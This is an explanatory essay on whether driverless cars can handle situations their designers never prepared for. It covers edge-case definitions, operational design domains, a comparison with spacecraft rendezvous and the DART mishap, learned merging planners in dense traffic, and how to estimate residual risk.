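# Whether autonomous cars can safely handle driving situations nobody programmed in advance

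## What counts as an unanticipated driving situation?

A driverless car drives with no human responsible for watching the road, whereas a car with driver assistance can steer and brake by itself but needs a person to keep watching. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, and Waymo reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Engineers prepare these cars for the situations they can think of and have the resources to address, but the cars also encounter other situations on the road.

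Human drivers also meet unanticipated situations. In 2011 a television camera in Japan filmed motorists who came upon a tsunami wave, made U-turns and drove away, which few of them can have rehearsed. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) open *Expecting the Unexpected*, a paper on designing machines for events that nobody predicted, with this scene. They suppose that the drivers in front had in mind something like a general rule to get away from danger, and that some of those further back never saw the wave and turned because the cars ahead were turning.

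### How a driverless car works

A driverless car in that queue would have needed five steps to get from sensor readings to a U-turn. The car first senses its surroundings. Waymo's cars do this with lidar, which measures three-dimensional shape with laser pulses; cameras, which read signs and the colours of traffic lights; and radar, which tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. They also use a detailed stored map. The software then recognises and labels objects in the readings, such as a cyclist, a parked van or a red light. It predicts where each moving object will go over the next few seconds. A planner picks a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at each point, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car repeats these steps many times a second.

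*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2020) includes choosing which goals apply at the moment, a function that is easy to overlook. The goal is ordinarily to reach the destination, but when there is a wave ahead, another goal has to take priority.

A tsunami could cause any of these steps to fail. Some recognition software can only assign objects to classes on its list. If the list has no class for a wall of water, the software will misclassify the wave or discard it, a risk that Marron and colleagues describe for unexpected objects in general. The prediction software may have no information about how water moves. The planner may rule out a U-turn across a solid line, even to escape the wave.

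Early developers built a separate module for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or traffic lights. Waymo now favours fewer and larger learned models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a fast component fuses the sensor data into objects, while a slower vision-language model, which can relate images to general knowledge expressed in words, interprets the whole scene. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. A separate validation layer then checks the trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The fast component is for moments such as an object appearing from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter", as Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov put it in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

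Waymo's example of a use for the slower model resembles the tsunami case. A vehicle is on fire on the road ahead, but the lanes may be physically clear, so a car that looked only for free space would drive past the flames. The vision-language model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo presents this as an illustration of the design and gives no test results.

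### What "programmed in advance" means

An unanticipated situation is easy to identify when a car follows hand-written rules. If an engineer has written a rule that the car must stop at a red light, anyone with access to the code can find it. When no rule fits a scene, the car falls back on a default, which may or may not be appropriate.

A learned model contains no such lines. Engineers choose the training examples, the structure of the model and a score for good driving, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. The finished model produces an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, and it has no rule for most of the scenes it handles correctly. In the literal sense, then, cars that use learned models routinely handle situations that nobody programmed.

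In a stricter and more useful sense, an unanticipated situation is one for which the designers wrote no specific rule, ran no specific test and knowingly collected no examples. I say "knowingly" because a fleet of cars records far more than anyone looks at, so a model could have learned something from footage of a burning van that no engineer knew was there. Designers also sometimes assume that the data cover a situation when they don't.

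Researchers describe novelty for the model as distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and what it meets in use. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, make the idea exact. Let $D$ be the set of training examples, each of them a sensor reading $x$ with its correct label $y$, and let $P_D$ be the distribution of those examples. A new reading $\tilde{x}$ with correct label $\tilde{y}$ is a "corner case" if and only if

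$$P_D(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \approx 0,$$

which means that the training data hold practically nothing like it. In a covariate shift the whole reading looks different although the things in it are familiar, so that $P_D(\tilde{x}) \approx 0$ while $P_D(\tilde{y}) > 0$. Fog does this to a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather. In a semantic shift the scene looks ordinary overall but contains something for which the training data have no label, so that $P_D(\tilde{y}) \approx 0$. Cityscapes has no aeroplanes either, and an aeroplane standing in a street would be a case of this.

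Under this definition, fog stops being a corner case for a model once engineers add foggy images to its training set. The definition does not depend on how often something occurs on the road. Schmidt and colleagues point to an earlier catalogue that classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have systems that operate only in traffic jams.

The sign $\approx$ is hard to define. No two camera images are identical, so no new image exactly matches the training data, and whether it counts as unanticipated depends on how one measures closeness. Philip Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example. Suppose engineers have collected data on dry roads and on wet roads. A frozen or flooded road is far from both groups, and the model has no basis for a response. A damp road, after the rain has stopped, falls between the two groups. The model may treat it as fully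 dry or fully wet, and its output may not show that this classification is unreliable.

### Five kinds of novelty

A child who crosses the road tomorrow is a new instance of a familiar kind, even though no car has been trained on that particular child. Learned models are meant to handle such instances, and designers test for them, so they are not unanticipated in the strict sense. Models can still fail on them. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

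New combinations of familiar things are harder. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, and Koopman combines them in two ways. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed pole that carries a stop sign, and the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two scenes look almost the same but require different behaviour. Such a scene is unanticipated if nobody prepared for the combination itself, so a team that has tested its cars at roadworks has anticipated the one with the construction worker.

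E-scooters are the standard example of a new kind of thing on the road. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, note that a new means of transport can count as an edge case when it is introduced, even if it isn't rare. Before the first e-scooters appeared, designers had no rule, test or example for them, so encountering one was a fully unanticipated situation until somebody collected the data.

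Designers also foresee some events but judge them too rare to handle. Koopman warns companies against neglecting to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes merely because they have not been through one. If a company considers earthquakes but writes no rule, runs no test and collects no examples for them, its cars are as unprepared as if nobody had thought of earthquakes. Under the strict definition, which goes by what designers did, the earthquake is unanticipated even though the company foresaw it. The tsunami belongs either in this group or among the events that nobody considered, depending on the team.

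The last group is situations that designers foresaw and prepared for but handled badly. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Koopman (2026) describes a driverless taxi that asked a remote assistant, a staff member who answers such queries, whether a bus had its signals active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The failure was serious, but everyone involved had anticipated school buses. In 2020, Harel and colleagues listed things that human drivers managed routinely and automated ones did not yet: cyclists weaving between road and pavement, hand signals from police, badly marked diversions, and a flood that the emergency services have not reached. These situations have been anticipated too, since an engineer who has the list can write tests for everything on it.

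The industry calls all five "edge cases", which obscures the differences between them. In his slides, Koopman (2018) told engineers that edge cases are "the stuff you didn't think of", a definition that depends on what designers know. Rahmani and colleagues found no agreed definition in the field and settled on a "novel or rare situation" that still needs specific design attention and will occur often enough across a full fleet to be a problem. By 2026 Koopman was using the term for anything under-represented in training, however common it is on the road. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility interviewed by Tech Brew (2026), calls edge cases "the unknowns". A school bus could be an edge case in Koopman's 2026 sense, if training included too few examples, but not in Carlson's, because designers already know about school buses.

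The related term "corner case" does not clarify the definition, because sources use it differently. Rahmani and colleagues reserve it for combinations of individually normal conditions, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking, and say that an edge case involves a single extreme value. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) reports a usage in which edge cases are corner cases that are both uncommon and novel.

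Under Koopman's latest definition, any car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has met an edge case. This is a sensible rule for an engineering team because it stops people from dismissing failures as bad luck. Another drawback of the definition is that it makes edge cases the cause of these failures by definition, so it can't be used to test whether cars do worse in unanticipated situations than in familiar ones.

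### Why some events stay unpredicted

Marron and colleagues give five reasons, some stronger than others, why even a better list of driving situations will never be complete.

People will invent new objects after the car is on the road, as happened with the e-scooter, and owners may not install the updates that deal with them. Missed updates are mainly a problem for privately owned cars, because a company that runs its own taxis can update the whole fleet. Even then, some car has to encounter the new object first. How much that matters depends on how strange the object is. A person on an e-scooter, for example, still looks a lot like a person.

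Developers also leave out unlikely events to save money and time, and count on other safeguards, such as help from people nearby. This does not support the conclusion, because the developers predicted those events and chose not to prepare for them, and a larger budget would shorten the list. The argument does show that cars will meet situations for which nobody prepared them, and for the passenger it makes no difference whether someone predicted them.

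The argument from geography is that successful systems spread to places around the world that their developers do not know. Operators of driverless taxis can control much of this. Waymo, for example, maps an area in detail before it carries passengers there, but maps do not record local customs. Koopman's examples from his own experience include the chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh left", in which drivers turn left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green.

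Combinations of features are the most important kind of unanticipated situation. If a scene has 30 features that can each be present or absent, there are $2^{30}$ possible scenes, just over a billion, and real traffic has far more than 30 features. No team can test them all, and Waymo, despite its commercial interest in sounding confident, writes that finding every edge case is impossible. But the raw count exaggerates the problem, because most combinations require no special response. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the example of an aircraft suddenly appearing in the sky in the camera image, which is unpredictable but usually irrelevant to driving. Combinations matter when the right action differs from what the parts would suggest, as with the hand-held stop sign. Koopman thinks the number of these is, for practical purposes, infinite. He may be right,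 but his evidence is a long series of examples, and nobody has a count. The number also depends on the model. Schmidt and colleagues observe that a known object in an unusual place can affect a model that relies on location as an unknown object would, but cause no trouble for a model that doesn't.

The last reason is malicious attack. Attackers look for whatever the developers failed to prepare for, so closing one gap sends them to the next. This is logically the strongest of the five arguments, but it concerns security more than ordinary road hazards, where no one is looking for the car's weak points. The two can overlap. For example, Koopman wonders how a car would interpret a student in a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it, and a prankster could wear the same shirt to confuse the car.

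Cars may still handle such events safely. Marron and colleagues think machines can often cope, as people do, and propose design principles to help them do so.

### The operational design domain

Engineers can also reduce the number of surprises by choosing where the car drives. A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. These can include geography, weather, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a system for freeways with fully controlled access, clear markings and no construction, in slow traffic and fair weather. The other is a vehicle that stays within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A car that could drive everywhere would have an unlimited domain, which the standard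 in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* assigns to level 5, the top of the industry's automation scale.

According to the standards body ASAM, the scenarios a vehicle may meet depend on its domain, which is why restricting the domain helps. Keeping to controlled freeways removes most pedestrians and all ordinary crossings, and keeping to daylight removes the covariate shift that darkness would bring. A low speed limit gives the car more time to react and makes any collision milder, though it doesn't remove any kind of object. In the arithmetic above, fixing five of the 30 features cuts the number of possible scenes by a factor of 32, to about 34 million.

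A car can still meet surprises inside its domain because the designers listed only the conditions they thought of. The first e-scooter could appear in the mapped area in daylight and fair weather, with every condition satisfied. Companies also widen their domains as they grow, and Koopman expects more cars in more cities to meet more edge cases.

Conditions can also change in the middle of a trip. In its guidance, the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* describes a continuous check of actual conditions against the specification, after which a car that has left its domain might, for example, move to a roadside parking lot and wait. Both approaches depend on the car detecting the change. A domain that excludes flooded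 roads protects a car only if the car can tell a flood from a large puddle, and Koopman's imagined model had no training data on flooded roads.

New international rules make foreseeability a legal matter. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, a global technical regulation of June 2026 requires a car inside its domain to prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. A parallel regulation is still pending. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. If regulators apply the phrase literally, a company that considered earthquakes and left them out would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable. That argument would be stronger for a company whose car encountered the first e-scooter.

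## Why is driving in dense traffic harder to specify than intercepting a spacecraft?

Engineers can specify nearly the whole task of a spacecraft that has to meet a satellite: where the spacecraft is, how it moves, where it must end up and what it must avoid on the way. Nobody has done this for a car in dense traffic, and many unanticipated situations come from the parts of the task that nobody has specified.

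### Well-posed problems

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set three conditions for a well-posed problem. A solution must exist, it must be the only one, and it must change continuously with the data, so that a tiny measurement error cannot make the answer jump. Predicting where a thrown ball will land from its starting position and velocity meets all three conditions, but working out how someone threw it from the landing point alone fails the second, because many different throws end at the same spot.

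Engineers use the term more loosely, calling a problem well-posed when they can state its goal, variables and laws of motion completely, compute a solution and check it. This looser meaning is the useful one for comparing spacecraft with cars. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) applies it to the control of spacecraft. The term also has a technical meaning for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. *Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous via Hybrid Feedback Optimization* (Chuy, Hale and colleagues, 2026) proves that its satellite controller is well-posed in that sense: sufficiently small errors in the model change the trajectory only by a bounded amount over a finite time.

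### Motion near an orbiting target

In a rendezvous, a "chaser" spacecraft approaches a "target" that is not manoeuvring. In 1960 W. H. Clohessy and R. S. Wiltshire published the equations that engineers still use for the final approach. They put the target at the origin, with $x$ pointing away from the Earth, $y$ pointing along the target's direction of travel and $z$ pointing out of the plane of its orbit. A dot over a letter means a rate of change and two dots mean an acceleration:

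$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + \frac{F_x}{m}$$

$$\ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{F_y}{m}$$

$$\ddot{z} = -n^2z + \frac{F_z}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the chaser's mass, and $F_x$, $F_y$ and $F_z$ are the forces from its thrusters. The target orbits the Earth at the rate $n = \sqrt{\mu/a^3}$, where $a$ is the radius of the orbit and $\mu$, the strength of the Earth's gravity, is $3.986 \times 10^{14}$ cubic metres per second squared.

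The term $3n^2x$ pushes a chaser that is above the target further up. Two thirds of this push comes from gravity weakening with height, and one third from the centrifugal effect of using a frame that turns with the orbit. The terms $2n\dot{y}$ and $-2n\dot{x}$ are Coriolis effects of the same frame. They make a chaser that moves forwards drift upwards, and one that moves upwards drift backwards. The term $-n^2z$ pulls the chaser back towards the orbital plane, so without thrust it swings from side to side once per revolution. No term contains $y$ by itself, so a chaser at rest 100 m ahead of its target on the same orbit stays there.

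The equations are an approximation that applies when the target's orbit is circular and the two craft are much closer to each other than to the centre of the Earth.

Suppose now that the chaser is at rest 100 m directly above the target, with its thrusters off. Call the starting height $x_0$. Integrating the second equation gives $\dot{y} = -2n(x - x_0)$, and putting this into the first gives $\ddot{x} = -n^2x + 4n^2x_0$. The solution is

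$$x(t) = (4 - 3\cos nt)\,x_0, \qquad y(t) = -6(nt - \sin nt)\,x_0.$$

After half a revolution, the chaser is 700 m above the target and about 1.9 km behind it. After a full revolution, when $nt = 2\pi$, it is again 100 m above the target but $12\pi x_0$, or about 3.8 km, behind. It falls behind because it started on a slightly larger orbit, which takes longer to complete.

Position and velocity at a single moment, given by three numbers each, determine this entire unpowered path. Hadamard's conditions hold because each starting state leads to exactly one path, and that path changes continuously with the starting state. Small errors can still grow, and an error of 1 m in the starting height becomes about 38 m along the orbit after one revolution. In an orbit 400 km up, where a revolution takes about 93 minutes, an error of 1 cm per second in the forward speed grows to about 170 m in that time.

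### A best answer that a computer can find

With the thrusters on, engineers have to choose the forces, and they can turn the choice into an optimisation. They divide the flight into $N$ short intervals. Since the equations are linear, the six-number state at the end of an interval is $s_{k+1} = As_k + Bu_k$, where $u_k$ is the thrust during the interval and $A$ and $B$ are fixed tables of numbers. A simple version of the task is then

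$$\text{minimise } \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \lVert u_k \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_0 = s_{\text{start}},\ \ s_N = s_{\text{goal}},\ \ \lVert u_k \rVert \le u_{\max}.$$

The sum penalises heavy thruster use, and the conditions require the chasing spacecraft to start at its current position, finish at the meeting point and stay within its thrust limit.

The interception problem is convex. If two thrust plans both satisfy the conditions, so does their average, and the cost function is shaped like a bowl with a single minimum. A solver that keeps moving downhill therefore can't get stuck in a false minimum. Chuy and colleagues rely on the same property in their controller, where a strongly convex cost function over a convex set of permitted inputs guarantees a unique solution. If the thrusters are too weak to reach the goal in the time allowed, no permitted plan exists, and a solver can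 establish that.

Some real requirements make the problem nonconvex. If the chaser has to go around a forbidden zone, one plan may pass to the left and another to the right, and their average goes straight through. Even so, Jain and Linares have an optimal solver that gives the best achievable result for both a docking of this kind and a plain rendezvous. They can score any learned controller against that result and can also tell exactly when one fails. For docking, a random search over training settings produced no controller that met the requirements.

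### What a safety proof covers

In *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission*, Chan and Mitra (2017) verified that one controller keeps a chaser spacecraft safe across a range of starting positions. The chaser weighs 500 kg and its target is in geostationary orbit. Motion stays in the orbital plane, so four numbers describe the state instead of six. The controller computes thrust as a linear function of those numbers, with one set of fixed multipliers between 1 km and 100 m from the target and another inside 100 m. Chan and Mitra chose the multipliers by minimising an objective function, which does not by itself guarantee that the chaser stays within hard limits.

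The verification software computes a region that contains every state the chasing spacecraft could reach from any start in a given set, because simulating flights one at a time could never cover every starting position. It then checks that this region never overlaps a forbidden region. The computed region may be larger than the true one, so an overlap can be a false alarm, but if there is no overlap, no violation is possible in the model.

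The chaser started at rest, within 25 m in each direction of a point 900 m below the target and 400 m behind it. Over about four and a half hours, it had to keep each thrust force under 10 newtons. Inside 100 m, it also had to stay within a cone from which it could see the target and move at less than 5 cm per second. If it lost power at any moment between 120 and 125 minutes into the flight, it had to drift without hitting the target. One of the tools took between 30 seconds and 10 minutes to check all 12 resulting conditions.

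These results have substantial limits. Chan and Mitra left out the docking itself, which covers the last 10 m. They modelled the target as a box reaching 0.1 m from its centre, although real satellites measure from about 1 m to 100 m, and they acknowledge that a reasonably larger box would have broken the guarantee. Their tools could handle power failures only in windows of up to five minutes, so covering a whole mission takes many separate runs. When the spacecraft starts from one direction, near 230 degrees in their coordinates, losing power is never safe. They also print the strength of the Earth's gravity as 3.698 instead of 3.986. If the software contains the same error, the verified target orbits nearly 4 per cent too slowly. This would probably make little difference here, but it shows that a proof applies to the model, which somebody still has to check against the spacecraft.

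### Driving on the same checklist

The car's own motion fits this scheme well. *Spatiotemporal Receding Horizon Control with Proactive Interaction* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes driving in dense traffic using a state, laws of motion, a cost function and constraints. The car's state also has six numbers: two for position, and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. A standard model of steering and tyres predicts how these change, and a solver finds a trajectory within milliseconds.

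Other road users are much harder to describe. Zheng and colleagues give each surrounding vehicle a position and a velocity, which they combine in a state $S$, and assume that it moves according to

$$\dot{S} = \xi(S) + w,$$

where $\xi$ is a rule for normal driving and $w$ stands for everything the driver does that the rule leaves out. Spacecraft engineers have unknown disturbances too, but theirs are usually small. Chuy and colleagues prove that their chaser ends up inside a ball around the meeting point, and they can calculate the ball's radius from the size of the disturbances. Zheng and colleagues point out that $w$ also has bounds, since vehicles obey physics and roads have edges. These bounds are very loose. Over three seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres per second can continue for 45 m, or it can brake hard, at 8 metres per second squared, and stop after 14 m. A planner that has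 to avoid every position in between gives up about 30 m of road for one car.

To make the problem tractable, Zheng and colleagues also assume that a driver who rear-ends another car is responsible for the collision, and that the sensors accurately report the position and speed of every nearby vehicle. Both assumptions are reasonable for a study of planning, but they remove much of what makes traffic dangerous. The first determines who is liable for a rear-end crash but does not prevent one, and the second leaves out hazards the sensors cannot detect, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van.

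Position and velocity are enough to predict a satellite's motion because gravity acts the same way on every object. On a road, what an object does next also depends on what kind of object it is, and new kinds can appear, as e-scooters did. Position and velocity also can't distinguish a stop sign in a construction worker's hand from one on a pole that a pedestrian happens to be holding. Designers can add variables beyond position and velocity, but they have to know which ones matter.

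Other drivers also react to the car. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network*, study junctions without traffic lights, where drivers have to settle among themselves who goes first. Each driver $i$ picks a sequence of actions to maximise

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{N-1} \lambda^{\tau} R\left(s^i_\tau, s^{-i}_\tau, u^i_\tau, u^{-i}_\tau\right),$$

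where $s$ is a vehicle's state, $u$ is its action, $-i$ means all the other vehicles, $R$ scores how well things are going, and $\lambda$ can give less weight to later moments. The driver doesn't know what the others will do, and their choices depend partly on the driver's own. At this stage, Tian and colleagues write, the problem "has not been well-defined yet and cannot be solved".

Tian and colleagues assume that drivers reason to a limited depth. A level-0 driver treats all other vehicles as stationary obstacles, which in practice means driving aggressively and expecting others to give way. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and plans the best response, a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. With a finite list of actions, a computer can then find the best sequence by trying every one. Tian and colleagues cite psychological experiments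 in which this theory often predicts people's behavior better than traditional game theory does. However, the plan can fail if the car misjudges the other driver's level, since two level-0 drivers could both enter the junction and two level-1 drivers could both wait.

Even under all these assumptions, driving can fail Hadamard's conditions. Suppose a car can turn either ahead of an approaching lorry or behind it. If the car slightly underestimates the lorry's speed, it may choose to go when the best plan is to wait, and there is no safe compromise between the two. A small error in the data can therefore change the answer completely, and exactly at the point where the best plan switches, both plans are equally good.

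### Goals and traffic rules

The goal of a spacecraft rendezvous can be specified as a position and a velocity. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bae and colleagues, 2019) states its goal as a "safe and comfortable merge into dense traffic". Any driver would understand that, but a computer can't optimise it until it is replaced with a formula. The paper's formula has seven terms, for speed, position in the lane, heading, jerkiness, rate of steering, being in the right lane and distance from the end of the road. None of them penalises a collision directly, though collisions count as failures in the results. Another team could reasonably have chosen different terms, and its car would drive differently.

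Tian and colleagues use a score that penalises collisions and also accounts for five other features: leaving the road, entering the wrong lane or crossing into oncoming traffic, coming too close to another vehicle, distance from the destination, and speed. Each feature has a weight, which engineers can either adjust until the driving looks reasonable or fit to recordings of human drivers.

Engineers can handle traffic rules that drivers must sometimes break by giving each rule a weight, which sets the penalty for breaking it. Suppose a van has broken down on a road with a solid centre line. If the planner treats the line as an absolute limit, as a spacecraft planner treats maximum thrust, the car has to wait until somebody tows the van. If crossing the line only carries a penalty, the planner can weigh that penalty against the delay. But a penalty low enough to get the car past the van may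 also let it cross the line to overtake a slow cyclist. Engineers can write an exception for broken-down vehicles, but then the car has to judge whether a van has broken down or is just waiting at a red light.

Traffic rules also conflict. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light, or a car may have to drive onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass. Traffic law sets the priority in some of these cases and leaves others to the driver's judgement. The constraints on Chan and Mitra's chaser never conflict, because the engineers who wrote them could check that a single flight satisfied them all.

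### Merging when there is no gap

A car has to change lanes before a junction, and the next lane is full of slow traffic. In Saxena and colleagues' simulation of this scene, each vehicle is 4 m long and the initial gaps are between 0.5 m and 3 m, so no gap is long enough for the car. A planner that searches for free space correctly finds none, and the car stays where it is. Human drivers get through by edging over until somebody makes room.

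A robot in a crowd predicts where everyone might go, finds that every path could lead to a collision and stops, although a person would have got through. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot" problem. More accurate prediction does not necessarily solve it. When a car is trying to merge into a full lane, a gap may open only once other drivers respond to its movements, so even a perfect forecast of what they will do if the car waits would show no gap. The planner needs a model, written by hand or learned, of how the car's movements change what others do.

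Saxena and colleagues trained a small neural network by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in simulation and is adjusted to raise its score. They tested it on a three-lane road with 60 other vehicles. The simulated drivers differed in how likely they were to slow down for the merging car, and in the harder version half of them also stopped and started at random. The car had to change lanes within 40 seconds and before its own lane ended, then stay in the new lane for 5 seconds. They did about 100 runs in each setting.

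They compared the network with a conventional planner that assumes other vehicles will keep a constant velocity. One version checked the first quarter of its planned path for collisions and the other checked the first half. A further competitor used a neural network to predict the neighbours' movements and planned around the predictions. The success rates in the harder version were:

| Planner | Cooperative drivers | Mixed drivers | Aggressive drivers |
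|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, checks a quarter of the path | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Constant velocity, checks half of the path | 23% | 21% | 20% |
| Learned predictions plus planning (easier test) | 99% | 97% | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.5% | 87% | 80% |

Without the random stopping, the constant-velocity planners succeeded in 18 to 36 per cent of runs and the learned policy in 87 to 90.5 per cent. The conventional planners hit other vehicles when they checked too little of the path and froze when they checked too much, and no setting in between worked well.

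The planner with learned predictions has the highest figures in the table, but its test only required the car to enter the lane, not to stay there for 5 seconds. The figures can't show which of the two learned methods is better at merging, because there is no shared test of success. Two studies of the same manoeuvre, with four authors in common, defined a successful merge differently. The reinforcement-learning policy merged faster, in 16 to 18 seconds on average against 24 to 29. The high scores for learned prediction weaken the claim that prediction can't solve the freezing problem. This planner kept updating its forecasts from what neighbouring drivers had just done, which presumably let it take advantage of a driver who was starting to give way.

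A failure rate of 10 to 20 per cent would be unacceptable on a road, although these failures include running out of time as well as crashing. Saxena and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee the absence of collisions, or even that the car will stay still when every action is dangerous. The simulation was also easier than real traffic in one respect, because a simulated driver always gave way to a vehicle directly in front, so a policy trained on such drivers learns that pushing in works. Although the experiment is good evidence that a planner has to account for interaction, it is only weak evidence of how well a car would merge among people.

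### Two spacecraft called DART

Spacecraft can fail even at a well-defined problem. In April 2005 NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. About 11 hours into a 24-hour mission, DART ran into the satellite. Both craft stayed in orbit and MUBLCOM resumed operating, but DART had met none of its 14 objectives for close manoeuvring.

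According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the trouble began with a satellite-navigation receiver whose velocity readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The software compared its own estimate of position and speed with the measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and restarted from the receiver's readings, including the faulty velocity. The new estimate then drifted away from the measurements until the software reset again, roughly every three minutes. Uncorrected, an error of 0.6 metres per second adds up to 108 metres in that time. Each cycle also triggered unnecessary thruster firings, which used up fuel.

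DART had a better sensor for close range, which could measure the distance to MUBLCOM with a laser. The software would switch this sensor fully on only after DART had passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 m in radius, 200 m behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m. From then on it could steer accurately towards MUBLCOM but had no reliable measure of the distance. A collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data. At impact, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation system put it 130 m away and retreating.

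The orbital equations were correct, but they need six correct numbers, and DART did not have them. The velocity error itself was not a surprise. The designers were required to tolerate errors of up to 2 metres per second, and a fix for the fault existed but the team never installed it. The pre-flight simulations missed the problem because they assumed a perfect velocity reading. The designers of the collision-avoidance system had not anticipated navigation data this bad. NASA's investigators also criticised the software's fixed, timed sequence of commands, which could not adapt to "unanticipated inputs", and recommended that future spacecraft have a collision sensor entirely separate from the main navigation.

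The other DART is the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, which NASA launched in 2021 to hit Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, and change its course. Telescopes and radar had given a rough diameter for Dimorphos but almost nothing about its shape. NASA's *SMART Nav*, written before the impact, describes the target as "mostly unknown" and explains that the spacecraft would have to guide itself for the last four hours, unable to see Dimorphos until about an hour before impact. Johns Hopkins APL's *SMART Nav* says that the laboratory's engineers, who worked on the navigation system, considered a range of possible shapes, most of them inspired by other asteroids.

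The navigation software first steered towards the larger asteroid, as planned. *Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software detected Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact and turned towards it 23 minutes later. The spacecraft struck Dimorphos, which is about 150 m across, at 6.14 km per second and within 25 m of its centre. Dimorphos turned out to be a squashed sphere, unlike the other near-Earth asteroids that spacecraft had visited.

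This success shows that an autonomous machine can cope with an object whose appearance nobody knows in advance. It is weaker evidence about unanticipated situations, because the engineers knew they lacked the object's shape and prepared for many possible ones. The rest of the problem was fully specified. Dimorphos moved under gravity and did not react to the spacecraft, the goal was to hit it, and success was unambiguous. An equivalent task for a car would be to meet a vehicle of unknown shape, guaranteed not to react to the car, on an otherwise empty road.

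### A car can usually stop

Braking gives a car an advantage that neither spacecraft had. A chaser that switches off its thrusters keeps moving, which is why the one in the example ended up 3.8 km from where it started and why Chan and Mitra had to verify what happens after a loss of power. A car that brakes comes to rest and stays there. Its stopping distance, once the brakes are on, is $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its deceleration. At 50 km per hour, a car braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in 14 m and 2 seconds.

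A car that can stop within the space it knows to be clear only needs to be right about the next few seconds of traffic, and it can slow down to give itself more time when a scene is confusing. It also doesn't need the best possible plan, since good drivers merge in slightly different ways and the differences hardly matter. People drive without solving Tian and colleagues' equation, so a machine may be able to drive well without a complete specification. But without one, engineers can't verify a car against a full list of what can happen, as Chan and Mitra did with their chaser. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a car that stops halfway through a merge may block both lanes, and one that stops in the path of a tsunami is in more danger than one that keeps moving.

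## How can the risk from unseen situations be estimated?

Engineers can't check a car against every situation it might meet, but they can try to estimate the risk from the ones they missed. They call this residual risk, the risk that remains after they have dealt with every known hazard. It depends on how often a car meets something its developers have never seen and how much harm follows. The frequency is easier to estimate than the harm, even though nobody can say what the unseen situations are.

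### The long tail

Koopman gives the example of someone trying to learn the Powerball lottery's payouts from a record of a million tickets. The record will contain many small prizes but almost certainly no grand prize, because the odds of winning it are 1 in 292,201,338. The record would describe nearly every ticket correctly but leave out the prize people buy tickets to win. Severe crashes can be missing from a car's training data because they are also rare. Koopman estimates that a driver who bought three tickets per mile would be roughly as likely to win the grand prize as to die in a crash.

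Roads have a long tail of situations, meaning very many kinds that are each rare but together common. Developers could ignore any one kind without adding much risk, but they can't ignore all of them.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary worlds to show how a long tail of rare hazards affects testing. The distances here are his divided by 100. World A has 100 kinds of hazard, and a car meets each one once per million miles on average. World B has 100,000 kinds, and a car meets each one once per billion miles. Both worlds are equally dangerous at first, because the car meets some hazard every 10,000 miles on average in either one. Developers drive 10 million miles in each world, then fix the software for every hazard they met.

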